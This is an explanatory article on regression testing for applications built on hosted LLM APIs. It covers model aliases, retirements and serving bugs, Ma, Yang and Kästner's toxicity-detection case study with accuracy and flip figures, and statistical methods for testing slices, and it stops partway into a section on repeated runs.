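# Regression testing for evolving LLM APIs: the 2024 paper by Ma, Yang and Kästner

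## How a hosted language model changes under an application

Because developing and maintaining a large language model is expensive, many companies that build one into their software use an LLM API, a service through which their program sends text to a model run by a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and receives the model's output. The provider can change the model, and an application built on it may then work less well even though its code has not changed.

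Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) approach this problem through software testing in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. The paper appeared in April 2024 at CAIN, a conference on AI engineering. Wanqin Ma was at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner were at Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that developers need regression testing for hosted models, and that ordinary regression testing must change fundamentally to work for these models.

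Suppose a news site uses a hosted language model to filter its readers' comments. For each new comment, the filter's code builds a prompt, the instructions and examples sent to the model with the user's input. Here the instructions are to classify the comment as "toxic" or "non-toxic" and reply with only the label, much like the simplest prompt Ma and colleagues tried. If the reply is "toxic", the code hides the comment. The developer tests the filter on a few hundred comments, finds that it works, and moves on to other things.

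The request also has to name a model, either by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, was a dated version that the provider promised to keep fixed. An alias, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, was a general name that OpenAI could point to a newer snapshot. A request could also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. A developer who wants stable labels would set it to zero, where the model should pick the most likely word every time, though Ma and colleagues note that outputs can vary even then.

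Developers rerun a regression test after a change to check that what worked before still works. In its classic form, the expected output is fixed. If the filter has a function that strips links from comments, a test runs it on one particular comment and compares the result, character for character, with the right answer. A single failure then signals a bug. With a hosted model, however, an update that improves the filter overall can still change the label for one comment, so a single failure is weak evidence that the filter got worse. Developers also usually run these tests when they change something themselves, but here the provider makes the change, and nothing in the developer's project triggers the tests.

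### Where the change comes from

The simplest way a hosted model changes under an application is through an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. If the news site's code asks for gpt-3.5-turbo, it gets whatever snapshot OpenAI has put behind that name. By November 2023 OpenAI had updated the model twice in this way. Ma and colleagues call such updates silent, although OpenAI did announce new chat model versions in a blog post on 13 June 2023, as its *Deprecations* page records. Developers who don't read the blog can still miss a change, because their program goes on making the same call. Eight days before that post, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) had quoted OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick as saying of the API, "The models are static there." That is true of snapshots but not of aliases.

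Providers still change which model snapshot an alias points to. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and repointed it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The company warns developers that the snapshot behind this alias will change regularly and recommends other models for production use.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known demonstration of how a model can change between versions. The researchers gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and counted the replies that would run as code without editing. The share fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting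 marks that make code display neatly in a chat window, and the test counted such replies as failures even when the code inside was correct.

They were right about ability, but a program that hands the whole reply to an interpreter can still fail, because the interpreter stops at the first stray character. The comment filter has the same weakness. Its code hides a comment only when the reply is exactly "toxic". If a new snapshot answers "Toxic." with a capital and a full stop, the filter publishes the comment even though the model judged it correctly.

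A developer can avoid moving aliases by naming a snapshot, but only until the provider retires it. The provider issues a deprecation notice with a shutdown date, after which requests fail and the developer has to adopt another model. On Anthropic's API, these requests return a "not found" error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024 and named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as its replacement. In tests by Ma and colleagues, some prompts were considerably less accurate after this change. OpenAI planned to switch applications that used certain older general names, such as "ada" and "curie", to new models automatically on the same day, but users of text-davinci-003 had to make the change themselves.

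Using the alias does not always avoid having to migrate either. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down its dated snapshot, and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

The replacement may also not support settings that the old model supported. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support custom temperatures. The developer of a filter that sets temperature to zero therefore has to remove that setting as well as change the model name, and loses one way to keep the labels consistent.

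Neither an alias nor a snapshot protects an application from a fault in the serving system, the machines and software that run the model and carry requests to it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. In its incident record, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company dated one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and listed the Claude API among the affected services. The postmortem that followed in September described three overlapping bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* summarises:

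- A routing error connected with the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for periods of several days.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

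The models' names had stayed the same throughout. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A fault like this may affect one in six of the comment filter's requests for an hour and then fade, so a developer who reruns the tests the next morning may find nothing wrong.

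Bug fixes also change a model's behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised developers whose applications take image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

The remaining route is a change in the product built around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in its coding assistant and related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. On 26 March, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered code quality.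 The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

These April faults did not affect the API, so a comment filter that calls Claude directly would have worked as before. A filter built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, could have behaved differently, because the SDK was one of the three affected products. Complaints about an assistant are therefore weak evidence that the model behind the API has changed.

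### What developers do when a model retires

Retirement is the easiest of these routes to study from outside, because it has a public date. In *When the Model Retires* (September 2026), Hyungjin Lukas Kim used those dates to study when developers move away from a retired model. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for commits (recorded changes to code) whose messages named a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google along with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". Kim found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026 and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Of those, 3,933 concerned a shutdown that had already happened. Two graduate researchers labelled a sample of 300 by hand and found that only 62% were moves away from the retired model. The others included updates to lists of models and commits that only mentioned the name.

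Of the 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown date. False matches were more common before shutdown, so Kim reweighted the figures using the hand labels and estimated the share at 82%, with a confidence interval from 79% to 84%. In the unweighted data, the median migration came 39 days after shutdown.

The 82% is the share of genuine migrations that were late, not the share of applications that broke, though Kim's abstract comes close to saying the latter. The two coders labelled only 40% of the genuine late migrations as production repairs. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% were tidying of model lists. Some developers will have left the symptom out of the message, and some of the programs were probably not in use. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that roughly a third of genuine migrations were late repairs to a working product. This estimate is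 crude because the hand-labelled sample was not a simple random one, but it is still a lot of broken software. The search also misses developers who never migrated.

Some failures were hard to notice because the program caught the error and carried on. This happened in 8% of the genuine migrations, including an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A comment filter that treats a failed request as "non-toxic" would similarly publish every comment with no obvious sign of failure. Few developers seem to have measured how the new model affected their application, as 4.5% of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite.

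Kim's other main finding is that migrations were late less often when notice was longer. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. In Kim's regression, multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. It is believable that longer notice reduces lateness, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API. That was a whole service whose users had to rewrite code, which may by itself have made them plan ahead. Late migrations were much more common than with the Assistants API when OpenAI retired models with about six months' notice. In the unweighted data, 59% of migrations from GPT-4 Turbo Preview were late, as were 79% of those from o1-mini and 97% of those from GPT-4 Vision Preview. Across 13 retirement events, the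 correlation between notice and lateness falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### Notice periods and shutdowns as of December 2026

OpenAI currently promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The company does not always give the full six months. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its deprecations page gives no reason. OpenAI's developer forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice".

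Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. In an older, undated version of its *Model Deprecations* page, Anthropic had promised at least six months. It also publishes a date for each active model before which it does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. These dates apply to platforms that Anthropic operates, while partner-run services such as Amazon Bedrock set their own. According to Kim, Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

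OpenAI scheduled its largest recent shutdown for 23 October 2026. It covered several versions of GPT-4, the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and older reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini. The shutdown appears to have happened on schedule. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off the old GPT-4 and o1 versions. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the whole group from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The volunteer-edited tracker endoflife.date also marks the models as ended, though its entries may only reflect OpenAI's schedule.

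The five models that Ma and colleagues tested should all now be unavailable on OpenAI's own API. The company shut down text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on 13 September 2024. It had scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to shut down on 28 September 2026, and that model no longer appears among the upcoming shutdowns. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo was on the October shutdown list, along with the snapshot behind it. Nobody can rerun the paper's experiment on that API in its original form. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.

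## The toxicity-detection case study and its results

Nobody can now repeat the experiment on OpenAI's API, but Ma and colleagues printed an accuracy for every combination of model, prompt and dataset, so readers can recalculate many of their results. They chose toxicity detection, the comment filter's task, because websites widely use it for moderation. They call the study exploratory, and it is small enough that the details of the data matter a lot.

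### Data, models and prompts

One dataset comes from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted comments for news sites and released its archive after closing in 2017. The archive records the share of crowd raters who found each comment toxic, so anyone using the data has to choose a cutoff for labeling a comment toxic. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, used a cutoff of one half, which labeled 7.99% of about two million comments toxic. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 comments, of which 41 were toxic. At the one-half cutoff, a random sample of that size would contain about 80 toxic comments, and almost never as few as 41. Ma and colleagues probably used a stricter cutoff or selected comments some other way, but they don't report a cutoff.

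The other dataset holds 174 GitHub discussions, 74 toxic and 100 non-toxic. The toxic ones come from *Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (2022) by Miller, Cohen and colleagues, including Kästner. They collected 100 toxic discussions from GitHub and recorded what had triggered the toxicity, whether it attacked people or code, and whether the language was severe. Entitlement, insults and arrogance were among the most common forms. Ma and colleagues drew the 100 non-toxic discussions at random from GitHub. Random discussions are usually calm, so this test contains few of the heated but acceptable arguments that a moderator would find hard to judge.

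They tried four prompts on each dataset:

- The simple prompt asks only for one of the two labels, as the comment filter's does, and puts the instruction before the text.
- The instruction-last prompt has the same wording but puts the instruction after the text, because models tend to give more weight to what they read last.
- The detailed prompt first explains that toxic comments can contain curse words, sound condescending, be mean to others, or make people angry without any offensive words.
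- The few-shot prompt adds two labelled examples to the simple instruction, one toxic and one non-toxic.

The five models date from March 2022 to September 2023. OpenAI trained the oldest, text-davinci-002, by fine-tuning, and the other four with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. Ma and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each of the ten pairings of an older model with a newer one as a possible update.

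The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent. The last row is the score of a program that answers "non-toxic" every time.

| Model and release | Civil: simple | Civil: instruction last | Civil: detailed | Civil: few-shot | GitHub: simple | GitHub: instruction last | GitHub: detailed | GitHub: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, Mar 2022 | 80.3 | 58.7 | 86.1 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 87.4 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
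| text-davinci-003, Nov 2022 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, Mar 2023 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 91.5 | 73.3 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, Jun 2023 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 92.8 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Sep 2023 | 68.8 | 51.8 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 63.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Always "non-toxic" | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

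### How often accuracy fell

Two datasets, four prompts and ten pairs make 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, the 58.8% that Ma and colleagues report, and 33 of those drops exceeded five percentage points.

Each model belongs to four of the ten pairs, so one weak model counts several times, and the 59% figure shouldn't be read as the chance that an update makes a prompt worse. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did badly. Accuracy fell in 24 of the 32 comparisons that end with it and in 23 of the other 48. Counting only moves from each model to the next release, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons.

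Many of the pairs are also not updates a developer would have encountered. The only silent update among them is from gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, under the alias gpt-3.5-turbo. Accuracy fell in three of its eight comparisons. On Civil Comments, accuracy with the simple prompt fell by 9.6 points, or 96 comments in a thousand, which is far too many to be chance. The other two drops were on GitHub, where the model classified seven fewer discussions correctly with the few-shot prompt and two fewer with the detailed prompt. Ma and colleagues compare the 9.6-point drop with a 5.1% gain for the few-shot prompt on Civil Comments, but their table shows a gain of 4.1 points (73.3 to 77.4).

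Retirements give more reason to worry. OpenAI named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so two of the pairs are migrations it asked developers to make. Accuracy fell in 12 of their 16 comparisons. Moving the instruction-last comment filter from text-davinci-003 to the replacement would have lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 51.8%. On GitHub discussions, however, the same migration raised the accuracy of three of the four prompts by 12 to 14 points.

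Updates often helped some prompts and hurt others. Ma and colleagues found this in 11 of 20 cases, counting each pair on each dataset as one case. The simple prompt lost accuracy in 15 of its 20 comparisons and the few-shot prompt in 9, which is part of their argument for tracking prompt versions.

### Why accuracy on Civil Comments is hard to interpret

Only 4.1% of the sampled comments are toxic, so a program that always answers "non-toxic" would be 95.9% accurate. The best accuracy reported for Civil Comments is lower, at 93.8%. Such a program would be useless as a comment filter, so higher accuracy on this dataset doesn't necessarily mean a better filter.

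On this dataset, accuracy mostly measures how rarely a model flags harmless comments. With the simple prompt, text-davinci-002 made 197 errors. Only 41 comments were toxic, so at least 156 of the errors were false alarms (assuming the model always replied with one of the two labels). Ma and colleagues also calculated F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags. They observed "similar results" but printed only the accuracies. An F1 table for the toxic class would have been more useful, because a program that never flags anything scores zero on it.

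Recent models have the same difficulty with this data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) studied 1.25 million Civil Comments posts, of which the crowd labeled 7.6% toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, so it disagreed with the crowd on at least 14% of comments. Labeling every comment non-toxic would have meant disagreeing on only 7.6%. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A change in how a model responds to one common word could therefore move its accuracy by several points. The crowd's labels are also imperfect, because most comments had only four raters, who did not see the comment being replied to.

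The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on Civil Comments with every prompt, by 11.8 points on average, but lowered it on GitHub with every prompt, by 16.8 points on average. Ma and colleagues suspect that the change of training method caused this. A more specific possibility, inferred here from their figures, is that text-davinci-003 answered "non-toxic" more often. On Civil Comments, that would remove many false alarms while missing at most 41 toxic comments. On GitHub, where 43% of the discussions were toxic, the added misses would outnumber the false alarms removed.

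The error counts support the Civil Comments half of this explanation. With the instruction-last prompt, text-davinci-002 made 413 errors, at least 372 of them false alarms. Its successor made 186 errors in total, so false alarms fell by at least half. The same calculation shows a fall with the other three prompts. The evidence from GitHub is less direct. The accuracies of text-davinci-003 there, between 64% and 67%, are not far above the 57.5% that a program would get by never flagging anything. With the next release, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, all eight accuracies moved in the opposite direction, as one would expect if it flagged more. This explanation is compatible with the one Ma and colleagues give, because the new training method could have caused the shift.

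A newer model behaves similarly on GitHub conversations. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) ran Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 conversations that people had labelled. It classified all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. If a model missed half of the toxic texts and made no false alarms on both of Ma and colleagues' samples, its accuracy would be about 98% on Civil Comments and 79% on GitHub.

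### Correct answers that became wrong

Because a change in accuracy shows only the net effect of an update, Ma and colleagues also counted negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one classified incorrectly. Overall, 10.9% of predictions were negative flips. Even among the 33 comparisons in which accuracy rose, 29 contained at least one.

With the detailed prompt on Civil Comments, accuracy rose by 7.7 points when text-davinci-003 replaced text-davinci-002, from 861 correctly classified comments to 938. Ma and colleagues report that 1.8% of the previously correct predictions failed, which is about 16 comments, so the new model must have corrected about 93 others. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss the 16 new errors. If most of them were toxic comments, as they might be if the new model was more reluctant to flag, the filter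 would now publish up to 16 of the 41 toxic comments it used to hide.

Some flips may be unrelated to the update. Ma and colleagues don't report how many labels change when the same model classifies the same texts twice at temperature zero. Yue relabelled about 60,000 comments with the same Haiku model in a later batch, and 2.4% of the flags changed. That figure counts changes in both directions and comes from a much newer model, so one can't simply subtract it from 10.9%. But it suggests that most of the flips in the 2023 experiment were real changes between models.

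Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub dataset but 90% of its negative flips. Each flip on a toxic discussion means the new model missed abuse that the old one caught, which is a worse error for a moderator than a false alarm. The imbalance also fits the idea that some updates made the models less likely to answer "toxic".

Within the toxic discussions, Ma and colleagues used the labels from Miller and colleagues to look for slices, groups that share a meaningful property, where flips were especially common:

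- Politics had triggered 25.7% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of those that flipped.
- Attacks on code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions and 33.3% of the flips.
- Severe language appeared in 54.1% of the toxic discussions and 66.7% of the flips.

These differences are suggestive at best. The slices contain only 19, 16 and 40 discussions, and the same discussion can flip in several of the ten pairs, so the flips are not independent. The three shares among the flips are also exact thirds. That would be quite a coincidence if they were calculated from all the negative flips, since the accuracy drops on GitHub imply more than 300 in total. The comparison may rest on a much smaller count, which Ma and colleagues do not report. The 90% figure shows a much larger imbalance and better supports their case for testing slices.

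### How confident the models were

One would expect flips to happen mostly on borderline texts, where the old model was already unsure. If so, a developer could watch the uncertain cases and worry less about the rest. To test this, Ma and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, which they define for an input *j* as

$$E_j = -\sum_i p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

Here *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that the model gives label *i* to that input. With two labels and natural logarithms, entropy is zero when the model always gives the same label and has a maximum of 0.69 when both labels are equally likely.

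Many APIs do not return these probabilities, so Ma and colleagues estimated them. They ran each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and used the share of runs that gave each label. If 19 runs give "toxic" and one gives "non-toxic", the estimates are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is about 0.20. If all 20 agree, the entropy is zero.

On average, the models were less certain about inputs that flipped. On Civil Comments, the mean entropy was 0.171 for negative flips and 0.051 for inputs whose result did not change, and negative flips had higher entropy for all five models. On GitHub, the means were 0.188 and 0.118, but the higher average for negative flips came from two models. For the other three, negative flips had lower entropy than unchanged inputs.

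Ma and colleagues also found that 63.8% of negative flips had an entropy of zero, meaning that all 20 runs gave the same label. They describe the models as "very confident" in these cases and conclude that an update can change answers far from the boundary between the two labels. Twenty runs are too few to show that any one input is far from that boundary. A model with a 14% chance of giving the other label would still give the same label 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs that all gave the same label.

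The temperature adds further uncertainty, because a setting below 1 makes the model's likelier answer even more likely. For a choice between two labels, a 14% chance at temperature 0.7 corresponds to about 22% in the model's unadjusted probabilities. Most of the zero-entropy inputs were probably more stable than this worst case. The finding is still evidence that some flips are not near-ties, but it does not show that two thirds of them were far from the boundary.

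The entropy figures are also relevant to whether an update can make a model less consistent while leaving its accuracy about the same. Ma and colleagues say gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 appears to be the most self-consistent model, but their averages don't clearly support this, since text-davinci-003 has lower entropy in four of the six categories they report. They have stronger evidence that the silent update to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 reduced consistency, because entropy was higher in all six categories afterward.

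### Predicting which answers will flip

When a model's weights are public, researchers can read its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs. Sheng and Lu did this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026) for five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

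Flips were common here too, even when average accuracy improved. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 gave wrong answers to 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Qwen2.5 had answered only about 41% correctly, so some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses. At the other extreme, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same update lost only 2.6% of the correct answers.

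Sheng and Lu then tested how well the old model's low confidence in an answer predicts a flip. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The old model's confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K (math problems) and 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval (programming). Choosing between "toxic" and "non-toxic" is most like answering a multiple-choice question, where flips did concentrate among the uncertain answers. This suggests that the boundary may matter more for a comment filter than the 63.8% figure implies, although Sheng and Lu did not test toxicity detection.

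The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, at 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. These scores assume the developer knows which of the old answers were correct. In live use the developer doesn't, and on all the questions together the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer often helped. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

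Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. In the three cases they report, accuracy rose 1.8 points in one, did not change in another, and fell 0.3 points in the third. The method works only while the old model is still running, so it cannot be used once the provider retires that model. Several of the signals also require access to internals that hosted models do not expose.

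A developer could instead ask the hosted model how confident it is, but this seems to work poorly. When Rahman and colleagues had a small local model rate its confidence in its toxicity labels from 0 to 10, even the best cutoff caught only 14% of its mistakes.

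## When a regression test should fail

A developer whose application uses an LLM API first has to decide what counts as a failed test. Ma and colleagues reject testing each input separately as intractable. In their case study, 10.9% of predictions were negative flips (correct before the update and wrong after it), so almost every update would fail such tests. They also reject overall accuracy, because it doesn't show where performance dropped or help the developer work out what to change in the prompt.

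Ma, Yang and Kästner propose testing slices of the data instead. The developer measures accuracy on each slice before and after a change, and the test fails if accuracy on any slice falls by more than a threshold. For the comment filter, one slice might be political arguments and another might be insults aimed at other readers. The test would fail if losses were concentrated in one slice, but not because of a few scattered flips.

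Ma and colleagues leave most of the details open. Their own slices relied on existing labels, which they acknowledge many datasets lack. They don't say how to choose the threshold. To handle random outputs, they suggest that researchers develop suitable statistical tests and ways to avoid needing large samples.

### Finding slices without labels

In *RETAIN*, Dixit, Lee and colleagues (2024) at Adobe address the problem of missing labels with a tool that compares two models' outputs on the same data. GPT-4 describes how the outputs differ, and GPT-3.5 then marks the outputs that show each difference. In a test on 100 synthetic examples with known errors, 69% of the outputs the tool marked had the error, but it marked only 38% of the outputs that had the error. Slices built this way would therefore leave out most of the relevant inputs. The tool still seems useful for exploring, since participants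 in a 12-person study found 165 errors with it and 86 with a spreadsheet.

A developer who already suspects that a slice exists can label fewer examples. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this on toxicity classification in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, using an algorithm to choose which examples a person should check. The best algorithms picked the examples they were least sure about, and on several slices they reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice labels.

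*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) builds slices automatically for an agent that fixes software bugs. It divides 500 bug-fixing tasks into slices of roughly 5 to 20 tasks each. Each slice groups tasks on which the old version behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After one model change, the share of tasks solved rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but performance fell on 13 of the 52 slices.

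Some of the 13 regressions may be noise, which would weaken the case for testing slices. Ma, Yang and Kästner count any rise in failures as a regression, even if only one more task fails. They also form the slices from the old version's results, so some slices consist almost entirely of successes, and random variation can hardly do anything but lower their scores. Rerunning the old model would probably make a few slices look worse too.

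### How large a drop is evidence of a regression

In the GitHub data, the slice of discussions that attack code has 16 inputs, so its accuracy moves by 6.25 points when one prediction flips between right and wrong. With a five-point threshold, a single flip could make the test fail, which Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A larger slice helps, and so does comparing the old and new models input by input, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Suppose that a share *b* of the inputs get worse after an update and a share *c* get better. The accuracy drop is *b* − *c*, and with *n* inputs its standard error is

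$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If 8% of inputs get worse results and 5% get better ones, accuracy drops by 3 points. With 200 inputs, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. It would take about 570 inputs for the drop to reach two standard errors, which is roughly the usual 5% significance level. Pairing the results by input reduces the standard error. If accuracy fell from 90% to 87% and the developer treated the two sets of results as separate samples, the standard error with 200 inputs would be 3.2 points.

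Even 570 inputs are too few for a reliable test. When the true drop is exactly two standard errors, the measured drop is smaller than that about half the time, so the test misses it. For an 80% chance of detection, Miller's sample-size formula requires the true drop to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 1,130 inputs in this example.

Hardly any application will have that many labelled inputs in each slice. For a small slice, the developer can use an exact test that uses only the flips. If the update made the slice neither better nor worse overall, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the chance that five flips are all losses is 1 in 32, or about 3%. For four flips, the chance is about 6%. With no gains, a slice of 16 inputs therefore needs at least five losses, a drop of 31 percentage points, to fail a one-sided test at the 5% level.

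The standard-error formula relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test sets with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from this approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend Bayesian intervals for small test sets, including for paired comparisons.

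Testing more slices makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of slices, but then a slice of 16 comments needs at least nine losses to fail, even with no gains. A developer with 600 labelled comments would probably do better with five slices of 120 than with 40 slices of 15.

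A statistically significant drop may also be too small to matter. Dixit and colleagues let the user set a "metric tolerance", a difference small enough to ignore. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The comment filter's developer could make the same comparison by running the old snapshot twice. If the result for a slice differs by four points between those runs, a three-point threshold is too tight.

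Many small slices will have too little data to support either a "pass" or a "fail". *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds a third result, "inconclusive". This will often be the right result for a slice of 16 examples, and it means the developer needs to collect more.

### Flaky tests and repeated runs

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though nothing has changed. In ordinary software, developers usually treat flakiness as a defect in the test. With a language model, the variation may come from the system they are testing, so they have to measure it.

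Running each input several times reduces this noise, but only up to a point. Miller gives the variance of the difference between models A and B as

$$SE^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}$$

*K* is the number of runs per input for each model. The two σ² terms measure how much each model's result varies between runs on the same input, and more runs shrink them. The ω² term measures how much the effect of the update differs between inputs, and only more inputs reduce its contribution. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, Miller finds that going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that can be reliably detected from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

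In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit for single scores. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness left to average out. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the error bar on a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The researchers recommend two or three runs, then using the remaining budget for new problems.

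That is a sensible starting point for the comment filter, though repetition should help more when comparing two models. Pairing their results removes the effect of difficulty that both models share, so randomness makes up more of the remaining error. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, and higher settings would add noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in a test, because the developer would then measure a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

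Repetition is more expensive for agents, since each run may involve many calls. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs for one scenario, or 5,000 for a suite of 50. Assuming a known baseline, the standard formula gives about 100 runs for a fall from 90% to 80%, but about 210 for a fall from 50% to 40%. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

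### Testing single inputs with 50 runs each

A developer can test individual inputs by running each one enough times. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this in July and August 2026 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard and 300 instruction-following prompts from IFBench. Each model answered each item 50 times, for a total of 135,000 calls.

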